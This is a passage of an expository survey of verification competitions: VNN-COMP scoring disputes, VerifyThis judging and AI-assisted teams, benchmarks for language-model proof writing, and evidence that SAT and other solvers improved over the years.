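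The organisers presented the 2025 results in July. While preparing their written report, they found that some counterexamples were valid on one type of hardware and not on another. They told the community on 19 November in a message titled *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (Wu, 2025), and decided to publish two sets of results. With zero tolerance, a counterexample counted only if it fully violated the property when the organisers replayed it. With a small tolerance, it also counted if it came within 10⁻⁶ of a violation. In the regular-track figures below, from Kaulen and colleagues, "incorrect" includes violations reported without a valid counterexample.

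| Tool | Score, zero tolerance | Score, 10⁻⁶ | Incorrect, zero tolerance | Incorrect, 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, and each of these could turn another tool's "holds" verdict into an incorrect result. SobolBox's correct "holds" verdicts fell from 1,122 to 740, and its incorrect results rose by the same 382. For the other tools too, the drop in correct "holds" verdicts equals the rise in incorrect results. Each tool was credited with the same number of violations in both sets of results. The organisers seem to have given tools points for reporting these counterexamples either way, so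 the tolerance affected only whether the counterexamples counted against other tools.

The ranking hardly changed, with NNV and nnenum swapping fifth and sixth place. The official placings follow the zero-tolerance results, which put NNV ahead. The tools' measured reliability changed far more. Of SobolBox's 1,494 definite answers, 3.7% were incorrect by one count and 29% by the other.

Neither count is clearly the right one. With zero tolerance, a counterexample may be rejected even though it makes the network fail on the machine where a tool found it. With a tolerance, a correct proof may be marked wrong. In the two-neuron network above, for example, y never exceeds 0 but equals 0 whenever x is −1 or less. With a tolerance of one millionth, x = −1.5 counts as a counterexample to the property "y never exceeds 0", because its output is within a millionth of the forbidden range.

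### The rule for 2026

The organisers settled on a compromise for 2026. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of the software that executes the networks, on the ordinary processor of the machine type the team had chosen. There were three possible outcomes:

- If the input was within the permitted range and the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had answered "holds" was wrong.
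- If the input was within the permitted range but the output missed a violation by up to 10⁻⁴, the tool still got full points, but the counterexample did not count against other tools.
- Otherwise, the counterexample was invalid.

This protects a correct proof from penalties based on a near miss, but it also means that two contradictory verdicts on the same task can both earn full points. In the example above, a tool that wrongly reported x = −1.5 as a violation of "y never exceeds 0" would score as much as one that proved the property. The new tolerance is also a hundred times larger than the one from 2025, although it affects rivals less. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes results reproducible but that the answer in borderline cases still depends on the software.

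Changes to rules and tasks make the error counts hard to compare between years. NeuralSAT had at most 17 incorrect results in 2025 and 94 in 2026, but the two competition reports list the same version of its code. If that is accurate, the increase comes from changes to the tasks and rules.

### Can rounding make a proof wrong?

The dispute over tolerance concerned counterexamples, but rounding can also undermine proofs. Many verifiers reason as if the network used exact arithmetic. Consider a network with a single neuron:

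- h = ReLU(x + 16,777,216)
- y = h − 16,777,216

In exact arithmetic, y equals x for every positive x, so a verifier could prove that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is between 0.5 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the first line rounds to 16,777,216 for all of these inputs, so y is always 0. The running network therefore violates the property on every one of these inputs, even though the proof is mathematically correct.

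Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but somebody who wanted a faulty network to pass verification could build one. VNN-COMP would expose this trick, because running the network on any permitted input would give the organisers a counterexample. A rounding error that only a few inputs trigger would be much harder to catch.

A verifier can account for rounding errors by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down, so that the computed range always contains the true one. PyRAT's developers say the tool accounts for floating-point errors, but in 2026 they limited this claim to ordinary processors. They entered the tool on a machine with a graphics processor, which it can use for large networks, so the claim may not cover all of its verdicts. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding errors are smaller in 64-bit arithmetic, but a proof still has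 to account for them.

### Does a probabilistic guarantee count as a proof?

In 2026, NNV again included its conformal-prediction method, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. A new Python tool from the same developers, n2v, also had one. The rules have no separate verdict for probabilistic guarantees, and the points for "holds" are officially for a "property proven". Since nobody checks the proof, a "holds" based on conformal prediction earns the same points as any other unless a rival refutes it.

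Such evidence can be much weaker. Suppose a network fails exactly when five of its input values each fall within a particular tenth of their permitted range, whatever the other values are. The violating inputs then make up (1/10)⁵ of the permitted inputs, or one in 100,000. A tool that draws 10,000 inputs at random has about a 90% chance of finding no violation. It could truthfully report that a random input is very unlikely to cause a failure, but someone who searches for a failure may find one quickly.

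If the inputs really arise at random and an occasional failure is tolerable, a user may prefer a 99.99% probabilistic guarantee for a large network to a proof for a small one. The scoring would be more informative if tools had to report which kind of guarantee they were giving. Neither NNV nor n2v had any incorrect results in 2026, but the published results do not show how many of their verdicts relied on conformal prediction.

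### Testing the verifiers

SoundnessBench, the benchmark with hidden counterexamples, can expose a faulty verifier even if the other verifiers miss the violation. Ladner and colleagues credit the idea to a 2024 paper by Xingjian Zhou, Huan Zhang and colleagues. Zhang also leads the α,β-CROWN team, which prepared the competition version.

It is hard to plant a counterexample that tools won't find by accident. Most tools search with projected gradient descent. They start from a random point in the box, repeatedly take a small step in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation, and return to the edge of the box whenever a step leaves it. For the vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team used 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. This works well if the output slopes towards the violation at the surrounding inputs, so counterexamples have to be planted where it doesn't.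 A verifier with sound bounds will not declare the property proved, however well the counterexample is hidden.

In 2025 the benchmark used a simple feedforward network. The 2026 edition had 60 tasks and added a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. The networks have about 1.7 million parameters and use only standard operations, so an error is hard to attribute to an unsupported feature. Using only standard operations also limits the test, because a verifier may handle them correctly and still have a bug in how it handles attention layers.

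In 2026, using the known answers for scoring was still an idea for the future. If the organisers adopt it, they should supply the counterexamples themselves, because the team that planted the existing ones also competes.

At least one serious error has come to light because a rival looked for it. Marabou, a verifier from Stanford University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, finished third in 2024. A footnote in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the α,β-CROWN team found Marabou to be unsound on the vision transformers. Marabou computed bounds and then passed the remaining problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. On some tasks where counterexamples should have existed, Gurobi reported that there was no solution, which Marabou would treat as showing that the property holds. A verifier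 can therefore give a wrong proof because of how it interacts with a program its developers did not write.

Verifiers can also test themselves. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the values inside it stay within the bounds it has computed. If the computed upper bound for a neuron is 2 and a sample produces 2.1, there must be a bug. This check takes little computation, but it finds only the errors that the samples reveal. ACT still had ten incorrect results in 2026.

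### What would a proof look like?

A certificate would let a checker test a "safe" verdict directly, without waiting for a rival to find a counterexample. For the two-neuron network, the certificate could consist of the split at x = 0 and the inequalities for each half. The checker would confirm that the two halves cover the whole range from −2 to 2, that the inequalities follow from the network's weights, and that they imply y ≤ 0.25. It could do the arithmetic with exact fractions, and it would not need a record of how the verifier chose the split or the slopes.

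A certificate for a larger network needs the same elements, but many more of them. Every case the verifier closes needs its own justification, so a search with a million cases produces a certificate with a million parts. Each part must also justify the bounds for all the neurons it relies on. Tools that run on graphics processors gain much of their speed by handling many cases at once in limited precision, and recording exact justifications would reduce that speed.

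Ladner and colleagues cite work on such proofs from 2022 onwards, including a method by developers of NeuralSAT for generating and checking them. NeuralSAT is well suited to producing them because it already combines bounds with clause learning, which SAT solvers use to produce their proofs.

Even a checked proof in exact arithmetic would not solve the rounding problem. The network with one neuron and a very large constant has a short, correct proof, but that proof does not establish how the network behaves in 32-bit arithmetic. A certificate for the network that people actually run would have to account for rounding errors, which depend on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers.

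### Controllers in a closed loop

Most VNN-COMP tasks pass each input through a network once. But when a network steers a car, its output changes the car's position and speed, which become the network's next input. ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for tools that analyse systems that change continuously, has a category for such cases. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth edition, which compared four tools on 12 benchmarks. Two of the tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, share developers with VNN-COMP entries.

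One benchmark is an adaptive cruise control. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and produces an output every tenth of a second. Two cars start 79 to 100 metres apart, both travelling at slightly over 30 metres per second, and the car in front then brakes. The tool must prove that for the next five seconds the gap never falls below 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at the initial speed.

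This takes 50 decisions. At each one, the tool bounds the controller's output, then uses the equations of motion to bound where the cars could be a tenth of a second later. It feeds that range back into the controller for the next decision. Any looseness in the bounds carries over to the next step and tends to grow, so even a small network can be hard to verify over a few seconds. The proof also assumes the equations are right, including a fixed value for air resistance.

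Another benchmark uses a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The system has nine networks with three inputs each, and the previous advice determines which network is used next. VNN-COMP's proposers removed this kind of switching from their database index.

Counterexamples are less straightforward here than in VNN-COMP. A simulation of continuous motion is an approximation, so a simulated crash does not strictly prove that the real equations lead to one. When a random simulation finds a violation, CORA therefore reanalyses that run with guaranteed bounds before reporting it. JuliaReach also uses guaranteed bounds when it follows a run from a chosen starting point.

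ARCH-COMP's organisers do not rank the tools. They say they aim to show the range of existing methods, and they warn that the choice of benchmarks may favour some tools over others. The tools also do not always solve exactly the same problem, which a single score would hide. For instance, immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously, while the benchmarks specify decisions at fixed intervals.

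Without a ranking, teams have less reason to guess or to tune their tools to the scoring, but also less reason to look for errors in each other's results. The organisers have kept some of the discipline of a ranked contest. *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) reports that teams submit their tools with everything needed to run them, an automated system runs them all on the same hardware, and the organisers archive the submissions and results so that others can repeat the evaluation.

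## How is a contest run when people write the proofs and people judge them?

At VerifyThis, contestants write their own specifications and a jury judges the proofs. The organisers choose problems that they assume no existing technique can solve out of the box (Ernst, Huisman and colleagues, 2019, *VerifyThis*). A team therefore has to guide its tool through the proof.

### Ninety minutes per challenge

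Thirteen teams of one or two people met in Prague in April 2019 for the eighth VerifyThis contest (Dross, Furia and colleagues, *VerifyThis 2019*, 2020). On the first day, they had 90 minutes for each of three challenges. A challenge describes an algorithm in prose and pseudocode, and each team has to program it, state formally what it should do, and prove that it does so. The teams chose nine different verification tools, and nine of the teams included someone who had helped develop the tool it used.

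The first challenge is usually about arrays, the second about linked structures such as trees, and the third about programs that run in parallel. The organisers try the problems beforehand. One property in the 2019 tree challenge took them nearly a day to prove, so they marked it as optional.

On the second day, the judges interviewed each team for 20 to 30 minutes while the other teams presented their solutions to one another. Each team had already filled in a questionnaire that asked, for instance, whether its program departed from the pseudocode and whether its proof relied on simplifying assumptions. The judges then chose the winners in private, without a points system. The official criteria are correctness, completeness and elegance. Ernst and colleagues say that the judges ask how much work is left, whether the specification captures all the relevant properties, and how easy it is to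 understand.

Most teams don't finish their proofs. Dross and colleagues list completion rates for 21 challenges between 2011 and 2019. On average, 20% of teams submitted a complete solution, and in three challenges nobody did. The judges therefore spend much of their time comparing unfinished proofs.

### Finding the largest element

In one short challenge from 2011, six teams had an hour to verify a method that finds the position of a largest element in a non-empty array (Bormer, Brockschmidt and colleagues, *The COST IC0701 Verification Competition 2011*). The method starts with position x at the left end of the array and position y at the right end. It compares the elements at x and y, drops the smaller one by moving its position inwards, and repeats this until x and y meet. For the array 5, 1, 7, 2, it drops 2, then 5, then 1, leaving 7.

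In Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications, a solution could look like this:

```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (x: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures 0 <= x < a.Length
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[x]
{
  x := 0;
  var y := a.Length - 1;
  while x != y
    invariant 0 <= x <= y < a.Length
    invariant forall i :: (0 <= i < x || y < i < a.Length)
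                ==> (a[i] <= a[x] || a[i] <= a[y])
    decreases y - x
  {
    if a[x] <= a[y] { x := x + 1; } else { y := y - 1; }
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is an assumption about the input. The `ensures` lines are the specification, under which the result must be a valid position and no element may be larger than the one at that position.

The proof depends on the second loop invariant, which states that every element dropped so far is no larger than at least one of a[x] and a[y]. This is true at the start because nothing has been dropped. If a[x] ≤ a[y], the method drops a[x], and a[y] is at least as large as a[x] and everything dropped earlier. The other case works the same way with x and y swapped. When the two positions meet, all the other elements have been dropped, and none of them was larger than the one that remains. The `decreases` line is used to prove termination, because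 the distance between x and y shrinks by one on every pass.

Dafny can check this argument by itself, but somebody has to think of the invariant. The team using KeY, a verifier for Java, first assumed that every dropped element was no larger than a[x] *and* no larger than a[y]. In the example, this assumption fails once the method has dropped 5, because x then points to 1.

Four of the six teams proved the method correct. The Dafny team and the one-person team using Why3 each took about 15 minutes of the hour. jStar's developers had added support for arrays only the day before and did not finish. AProVE, a tool for proving termination, showed in under five seconds that the method always stops.

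### Correct proofs about wrong programs

Even a short specification is easy to get wrong. The next challenge in 2011 was to find the largest value in a tree. In the rush, the Dafny team required the result to be at least as large as every value in the tree but forgot to require that it occur in the tree. A program that returned the largest value plus one would have satisfied this specification. The omission made the task easier, at least for some tools. KeY proved the first requirement automatically within a minute, but its team needed over 200 manual steps to prove that the result occurs in the tree.

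In 2019 a weak specification hid real errors. The second challenge included an algorithm that finds, for each number in a sequence, the position of the nearest smaller number to its left. If there is none, the answer is 0. The organisers asked for proofs of three properties:

- *Index*: the reported position lies to the left of the number.
- *Value*: if the reported position is not 0, the number there is smaller.
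- *Smallest*: there is no smaller number between the reported position and the number itself.

The algorithm keeps a stack of earlier positions that might still be the answer for a later number. Both teams using the proof assistant Coq wrote a version that removed the nearest smaller number from the stack after finding it, although later numbers may need it again. The Refiners, who used another proof assistant, Isabelle, wrote a version in which no number ever had a smaller one to its left. The results for the sequence 1, 3, 2 would be as follows.

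| Program | Output | Index | Value | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0, 1, 1 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Removes the answer from the stack | 0, 1, 0 | Holds | Holds | Violated |
| Never finds a smaller number | 0, 0, 0 | Holds | Holds | Violated |

*Index* and *Value* are true of all three programs. One Coq team and The Refiners proved both properties during the contest, and their proofs were correct even though their programs were not. None of the three teams completed *Smallest*, which would have exposed the errors. The Refiners noticed their error only when they revised their solution after the contest. They had already won the prize for best overall team, so the judges had apparently missed the error too.

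### What does this format measure?

Unlike the automated contests, VerifyThis tests whether people can turn an informal requirement into a useful specification. *VerifyThis tasks in sv benchmarks* (Ernst, 2019) reports that six VerifyThis challenges have become SV-COMP tasks, and in that form they test only the proof. Ernst warns that they are still hard for automatic verifiers, partly because they require statements about all elements of an array and proofs by induction.

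There are often several correct ways to write a specification, and the choice affects the proof. Ernst and colleagues give the example of a sorted list. A team can specify that each element is no greater than the next one, or that each element is no greater than every later one. The two are equivalent, but deriving the second from the first takes a proof by induction, which an automatic prover may not find. A team that needs to assume a sorted input is therefore better off with the second.

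Such choices make it hard to separate the tool from its user. In the first challenge of 2019, two teams used Isabelle to split a sequence into rising and falling stretches. The Refiners represented the stretches as lists of lists, which suited Isabelle well, while the Bashers stored the positions of the cuts, which did not. A ranking by tool would have given Isabelle two very different results. Ernst and colleagues conclude that the contest measures people and tools together, and they suggest experiments to help separate the two. For example, a team could try to reproduce another team's solution with its own tool, or the organisers could hand out the invariants in a sealed envelope for teams that get stuck.

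The judging is also subjective. Dross and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' background and expectations may have biased them. Deciding whether a solution is complete also takes judgement. They count The Refiners' solution to the first challenge as complete although an optional proof was unfinished. SV-COMP's scores depend on judgement too, for instance in how the organisers group the tasks, but anyone can recompute those scores from the published results, whereas the judges' interviews can't be rerun.

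Progress from year to year is hard to measure because the organisers set new problems each time. Dross and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 21 completion rates to find out what makes a challenge hard. Their results suggest that most editions since 2015 have been harder than the early ones, but the evidence is weak because their categories require estimating about 20 coefficients from those 21 challenges.

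### Months instead of minutes

VerifyThis also runs long-term challenges, in which research groups spend months on a real system. These are meant to show the practical value of formal methods and to get groups to share specifications and proofs, according to *The VerifyThis Collaborative Long-Term Challenge Series* (Ahrendt, Ernst and colleagues, 2025).

The first challenge began in August 2019 and concerned HAGRID, a server that stores people's public encryption keys under their email addresses. VerifyThis describes it as about 6,000 lines of Rust already in production. The challenge had eight parts, or "missions", including privacy, thread safety and termination.

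Huisman, Monti and colleagues (2020) collected the five contributions in *VerifyThis Long-term Challenge 2020*. Two dealt with security, one of them by testing. The other three proved that a key server does what it should when people add, look up or delete keys, but each team had written its own, much simpler server:

- The KeY team's first version had 69 lines of Java and 82 lines of specification. It held at most 1,024 users and represented email addresses and keys as whole numbers, because text would have made the proofs much harder. The team had tried to make confirmation codes expire, but dropped this because a code could still be valid when the tool evaluated the specification and expire before the program checked the time.
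- A team from the company AdaCore verified 500 of the 1,300 lines of its server in SPARK, a language designed for verification. The server worked, but it lost all its data when switched off. It also showed the confirmation link in the browser instead of emailing it, so it did not establish that a user owned the address.
- The Why3 team stored its data in files and produced a program that ran from the command line. The team wrote that a verified alternative to HAGRID, with guarantees about privacy and concurrency, would have to start with a significant allocation of people.

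None of the three covered privacy or thread safety, but they produced working prototypes with verified cores. The AdaCore tool checked all its proofs in about a minute. The community decided that work on the challenge should continue.

Later challenges had fewer visible results. Between September 2021 and February 2023, the community held five online discussions about a small blockchain program for a casino. Marmsoler, of the University of Exeter, has since used a casino contract from the challenge to demonstrate Isabelle/Solidity, a tool for verifying such programs. In April 2023 the organisers proposed a more ambitious goal. VerifyThis' *Memcached* describes it as a verified drop-in replacement for memcached, a data store that companies including Google and Amazon use to speed up their services. The VerifyThis timeline records no finished replacement. After a discussion of memcached in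 January 2024, it lists only talks on specification languages and related tools.

The long-term challenges removed the time limit and the ranking. The results suggest that the time limit was not the main obstacle to verifying real systems, since even with half a year the teams worked on simplified copies of them. The teams also had less reason to finish than contestants do, because nobody ranked them.

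### Language models join the teams

The on-site contest now lets teams use AI tools, but they must name the tools in their solutions. The 2025 edition in Hamilton and the 2026 edition in Turin both had this rule, which Ayoun (2026) repeats in the call for participation, *VerifyThis 2026*. Teams still had at most two members, and some could take part remotely.

In 2026, 24 teams competed, according to LMF, a French laboratory with two winning teams. One of these, Li-yao Xia and Jacques-Henri Jourdan, won the overall prize. The judges also gave a separate prize for the "Most Impressive Use of AI" to Nicolas Klose, who competed alone as NaginAI, according to VerifyThis' *Latest Awards*. The overall ranking was open to teams with and without AI.

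The rule doesn't require teams to say which parts a model wrote. This matters little for a loop invariant, because the verification tool checks it. But if a model writes the specification and nobody on the team reads it closely, the tool may accept a proof of the wrong property. The judges have to discover this in the interview, and in 2019 they had trouble doing so even when people had written everything.

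### Benchmarks without a jury

Researchers have also turned this kind of work into benchmarks that a program can score. *VerifyThisBench* (2025) divides 41 VerifyThis challenges from 2011 to 2024 into 154 tasks, all described in prose. A language model has to write the program, the specification and the proof. In the first results, o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, had a pass rate of under 4%. Models have improved a great deal since, so this figure is useful mainly as a baseline.

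Results also depend on the language. *AlgoVeri* (2026) sets the same classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, so that differences between problems don't distort the comparison. Dafny and Verus, which checks Rust programs, pass most of the logical work to an SMT solver, but the model has to supply invariants and occasional hints. For a search in a sorted list, for example, the model must state that everything to the left of the current position is smaller than the target. In Lean, a proof assistant, the model builds the proof with commands called tactics. A model may therefore verify an algorithm in Dafny and still fail to write the Lean proof.

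*VeriContest* (2026) uses 1,006 problems from programming competitions, all for Verus. Its developers built the first 91 by hand. Every problem comes with a description, a specification that experts have validated, Rust code that passed the original competition's tests, and a proof that Verus accepts, so the benchmark can test writing specifications, code and proofs separately. If the specification is fixed, the model only has to write a program and a proof, and Verus can do most of the scoring. The scorer must still check that the model hasn't altered the specification or assumed what it was supposed to prove.

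Scoring a specification is harder, because Verus can only check whether a program satisfies it. A model that writes all three parts could write a specification that every program satisfies, and Verus would accept the proof. *VeriContest* therefore includes positive and negative tests. In general, a positive test pairs an input with a right answer, which the specification must accept, and a negative test pairs an input with a wrong answer, which it must reject.

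For the sequence 1, 3, 2 from the 2019 challenge, the right answer is 0, 1, 1, and a negative test might use the wrong answer 0, 0, 0. A specification that consists only of *Index* and *Value* accepts both answers, so the negative test shows that it is too weak. Positive tests catch specifications whose assumptions no input can satisfy, such as one that assumes the sequence is both empty and non-empty. Any program is trivially correct under such a specification, but a positive test exposes the fault because the specification rejects an ordinary sequence.

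These tests would have caught the mistakes the teams made in 2011 and 2019 if someone had included the right examples. But even if a proof covers every input, the evidence that its specification is right still comes from a limited number of examples and an expert's reading.

*Verus-SpecGym*, a benchmark for translating prose into specifications, argues that this translation becomes the bottleneck as AI agents get better at writing code and proofs. The VerifyThis results make this plausible. Contestants have usually run out of time on the proofs, and if models write the proofs instead, a larger share of the remaining errors will be in the specifications.

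### What is left for a person to judge?

After a proof checker accepts a proof, somebody still has to judge whether the specification describes what the user wanted and examine what the proof assumes. In 2019, the team using the model checker mCRL2 proved all three properties of the algorithm for nearest smaller numbers in less than an hour, but only for sequences of up to six numbers, each with four possible values, which makes 5,461 sequences. Another team described its stack with axioms, which the tool takes as true, so an error in one of them might have made the proof worthless.

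A third question is whether the program in the proof behaves like the one that will run. For parallel programs, this depends on which operations the tool treats as one uninterruptible step. If the tool treats reading and updating a number as one step, it may prove that no updates get lost, although on a real processor another thread could change the number between the read and the update. Ernst and colleagues write that judges can settle such points only by talking to the team, because they need to know what a proof in that tool implies.

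Experts can examine each specification in a benchmark once, and it can then be reused for any number of models. This makes the results repeatable, unlike those of VerifyThis. But the experts' approval covers only the problems in the benchmark, so when a model writes a specification for a new program, somebody has to examine that one too.

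## Have the competitions made the tools better?

Researchers have run old and new SAT solvers side by side, which gives good evidence that the solvers improved over the years in which they competed. Such evidence is scarcer for SMT solvers, software verifiers and neural network verifiers. It is harder still to show that the contests caused the improvement, or that it reached people who use the tools outside the contests.

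### Past winners on the same computers

Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva wrote Grasp, the solver that introduced clause learning in the 1990s. When a solver with clause learning reaches a dead end, it adds a clause that rules out the choices that led there. Both men have since argued that SAT solving has had no major breakthrough in nearly two decades.

Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, set out to refute this. They collected the winners of the SAT Competition since 2002, added Grasp and a winner from 1992, and ran them all on the same 2016 computers, with 5,000 seconds per formula. The 2,000 formulas came from six editions of the competition. In a later talk, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, added more solvers and formulas. These are some of the counts of solved formulas:

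| Solver | 2004 set (324) | 2022 set (400) | 2023 set (400) | Anniversary set (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp, 1997 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 795 |
| zChaff, 2004 | 113 | 32 | 57 | 1,890 |
| MiniSat, 2006 | 167 | 147 | 125 | 2,700 |
| Glucose, 2012 | 237 | 201 | 156 | 3,199 |
| Kissat, 2020 | 264 | 276 | 220 | 3,886 |
| 2022 winner | 263 | 281 | 232 | 3,930 |
| 2023 winner | 261 | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |

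Progress was uneven. The winners of 2016, 2017 and 2018 each solved 237 formulas from the 2022 set, and the 2020 winner solved 276. An earlier jump came in 2005, when the winner used a separate program to simplify each formula before solving it. It solved 148 formulas, compared with 77 for BerkMin from 2003. Biere and colleagues estimate that such jumps happen every three to five years.

All four researchers have organised or entered the SAT Competition, and they acknowledge that they have an interest in finding progress. They also point out that developers tune new solvers on formulas from past competitions, which favours newer solvers on the older sets. The 2023 set is a fairer test because it is newer than every solver in the table except the last. The count on that set still rose from 125 for MiniSat to 232 for the 2022 winner.

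The gap between two successive winners is weak evidence of progress, because it can depend on which set of formulas is used. The 2023 winner solved 53 more formulas than the 2022 winner on the 2023 set, but nine fewer on the 2022 set. Teams contribute some of the formulas themselves, and Biere and colleagues suspect that in 2023 several teams contributed ones that suited their own methods. CaDiCaL, the 2019 runner-up, solved 256 formulas in the 2023 set, more than any of the winners from 2020 to 2022. The improvement since 2006, by contrast, appears in every set.

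### Better algorithms or faster computers?

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared the contributions of software and hardware. They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas. The table gives the average share of formulas solved.

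| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| New solvers | 46.8% | 95.5% |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. The two combinations tie at 124 formulas if a formula counts as solved when any of the three solvers solved it.

Hardware's share of the progress depends on which solvers are compared, since the newer computer added about 14 percentage points for the old solvers and 49 for the new ones. Likewise, the newer solvers added about 21 points on the old computer and 56 on the new one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned recent solvers to modern hardware. MapleSat19, which won in 2019, solved 195 formulas on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where both of the other new solvers solved more.

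The experiment also included solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who implemented several generations of algorithms in a uniform style without hardware tricks. On the 2019 computer, his basic solver without clause learning solved four formulas, and his solver with clause learning solved 98. Since the same person wrote both, this is good evidence that most of the difference came from the algorithm.

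Biere and colleagues call the experiment "bogus", mainly because nobody checked the answers. For one formula, the old solver zChaff reported "satisfiable" within 0.1 seconds, while all the others except Grasp reported "unsatisfiable". Biere and colleagues found nine more discrepancies in the old solvers' results on the new computer. Biere wrote CaDiCaL, one of the three new solvers, so he is not neutral, but his objection is sound. Correcting the errors would make the newer algorithms look better. The museum project avoided the problem by repairing the old solvers, which took nearly 10,000 lines of patches.

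### Evidence for the other tools

SMT-COMP's yearly results cannot replace such a study for SMT solvers, because the competition's sample of formulas changes every year and leaves out the easiest ones. Solvers could improve even as the share of formulas they solved fell.

Some indirect evidence comes from the SAT solvers that many SMT solvers contain. Bruno Dutertre ran SAT solvers from 2019 on formulas derived from SMT problems about machine words. According to Biere and colleagues, he found improvements over MiniSat, but the solvers ranked differently than in the SAT Competition, whose second-best solver came seventh in his tests.

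SV-COMP's collection grows every year, so its scores are not comparable between editions either. But the organisers also run verifiers from earlier years that no longer have a team, which allows a rough comparison. In 2026, on tasks about whether a program can reach a forbidden function, one of these, VeriAbsL, scored 14,404 points, while the official winner, CPAchecker, scored 12,866. Beyer and Strejček exclude tools without a team from the ranking, so the medal table does not show that an older tool did better.

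This is weak evidence of stagnation, because the organisers let unsupported tools use an older witness format that they no longer accept from others. The order is reversed in the overall ranking, where UAutomizer won with 31,472 points and Bubaak, the best verifier without a team, scored 19,763. That comparison may be unfair to the older tools, since nobody has adapted them to the latest tasks. A proper study would run versions of each verifier from several years on one fixed set of tasks and accept the same witness formats from all of them.

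Neural network verifiers share at least one old benchmark, a set of 186 collision-avoidance tasks. Some of these originally took days or never finished, but in 2026 three tools settled every one in under two minutes. This is clear progress, though faster computers and years of tuning on the same networks probably account for some of it. The α,β-CROWN team also told Kaulen and colleagues that a new technique cut total running time by more than half on tasks about controller stability.

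VNN-COMP scores each tool relative to the best tool on each benchmark, so its scores would not show progress even if the tasks stayed the same. If every tool solved twice as many tasks the next year, the scores would not change. The SAT Competition (2009) proposed a score that depends only on the tasks, the limits and the hardware, so that organisers could score past winners alongside new entrants. VNN-COMP could do the same with a small fixed benchmark, and its organisers list benchmarks for tracking year-to-year progress as future work.

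### Did the contests cause the progress?

Some of the most important ideas are older than the contests. Clause learning dates from 1996, six years before the annual SAT Competition began. Grasp, Chaff and BerkMin, three influential early solvers, all appeared at conferences on chip design, which suggests that demand from chip designers drove some of the early work. CROWN, the bound-propagation method behind α,β-CROWN, came out in 2018, two years before the first VNN-COMP.

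The contests probably had more influence on how ideas spread. MiniSat combined with the simplifier SatElite won in 2005, and many later winners also used SatElite. Versions of MapleSAT won every year from 2016 to 2019, each extended by a different group. The winners of 2021 and 2022 both built on Kissat, which had won in 2020. Developers can see from public results which techniques are worth copying, and published code makes copying easy. Still, MiniSat's developers wanted to give the community a compact, readable solver, so some of this sharing might have happened without a contest.

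One way to look for a causal effect is to compare how solvers perform on tasks the contests measure and on tasks they don't. The SAT Competition's main track gives each solver one formula at a time. Many users instead give a solver a long series of related formulas, which lets it save work by reusing what it has learned. Biere and colleagues cite a study that tested winners from 2016 to 2020 on such series, taken from problems in which the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. The winners did no better than MiniSat, except on two families of problems.

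This result is what we would expect if solvers improve mainly at what the competition rewards. But Biere and colleagues also cite newer work on a different use of solvers, finding the variables that have the same value in every solution, in which CaDiCaL did far better than MiniSat. The evidence is therefore mixed, and neither result separates the competition's effect from that of everything else developers were doing.

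SV-COMP's witness rules have had a clearer effect on tools. The competition introduced witness validation in 2015 and later made points depend on it. In 2026 it stopped accepting the original format for most correctness witnesses, so teams that wanted those points had to use a newer one. It still accepts the original format for violation witnesses, but developers of validators are losing interest in it, and Beyer and Strejček plan to abandon it. Such rules can change what a tool produces within a year or two. They can also hold tools back, as when the SAT Competition's proof requirement kept parity reasoning out of its main track.

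### Measurement and shared formats

Developers need reliable measurements to tell whether a change improves their tool. SV-COMP uses BenchExec, a program that limits and records the processor time and memory each run uses. Measuring these accurately is difficult because a verifier may start an SMT solver as a separate process, and timing only the verifier's own process would leave out the solver's processor time.

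Each team also writes a small module that BenchExec uses to start the team's tool and interpret its output. Anyone can then run dozens of verifiers under the same conditions without learning how each one works. The organisers archive the tools, tasks and results on Zenodo, a public research repository.

Older SAT solvers had no such archive, and some are now hard to find or run. Fichte and colleagues found that the source code of siege, a solver from 2003, seemed to be lost, and they could not get BerkMin to run on a modern version of Linux. They compare their search to "digging through a burnt library". But the formulas caused few problems, because solvers still use a file format that David Johnson and Michael Trick proposed in 1993 for an early series of computing challenges. A solver from 1996 could read the same files as one from 2019.

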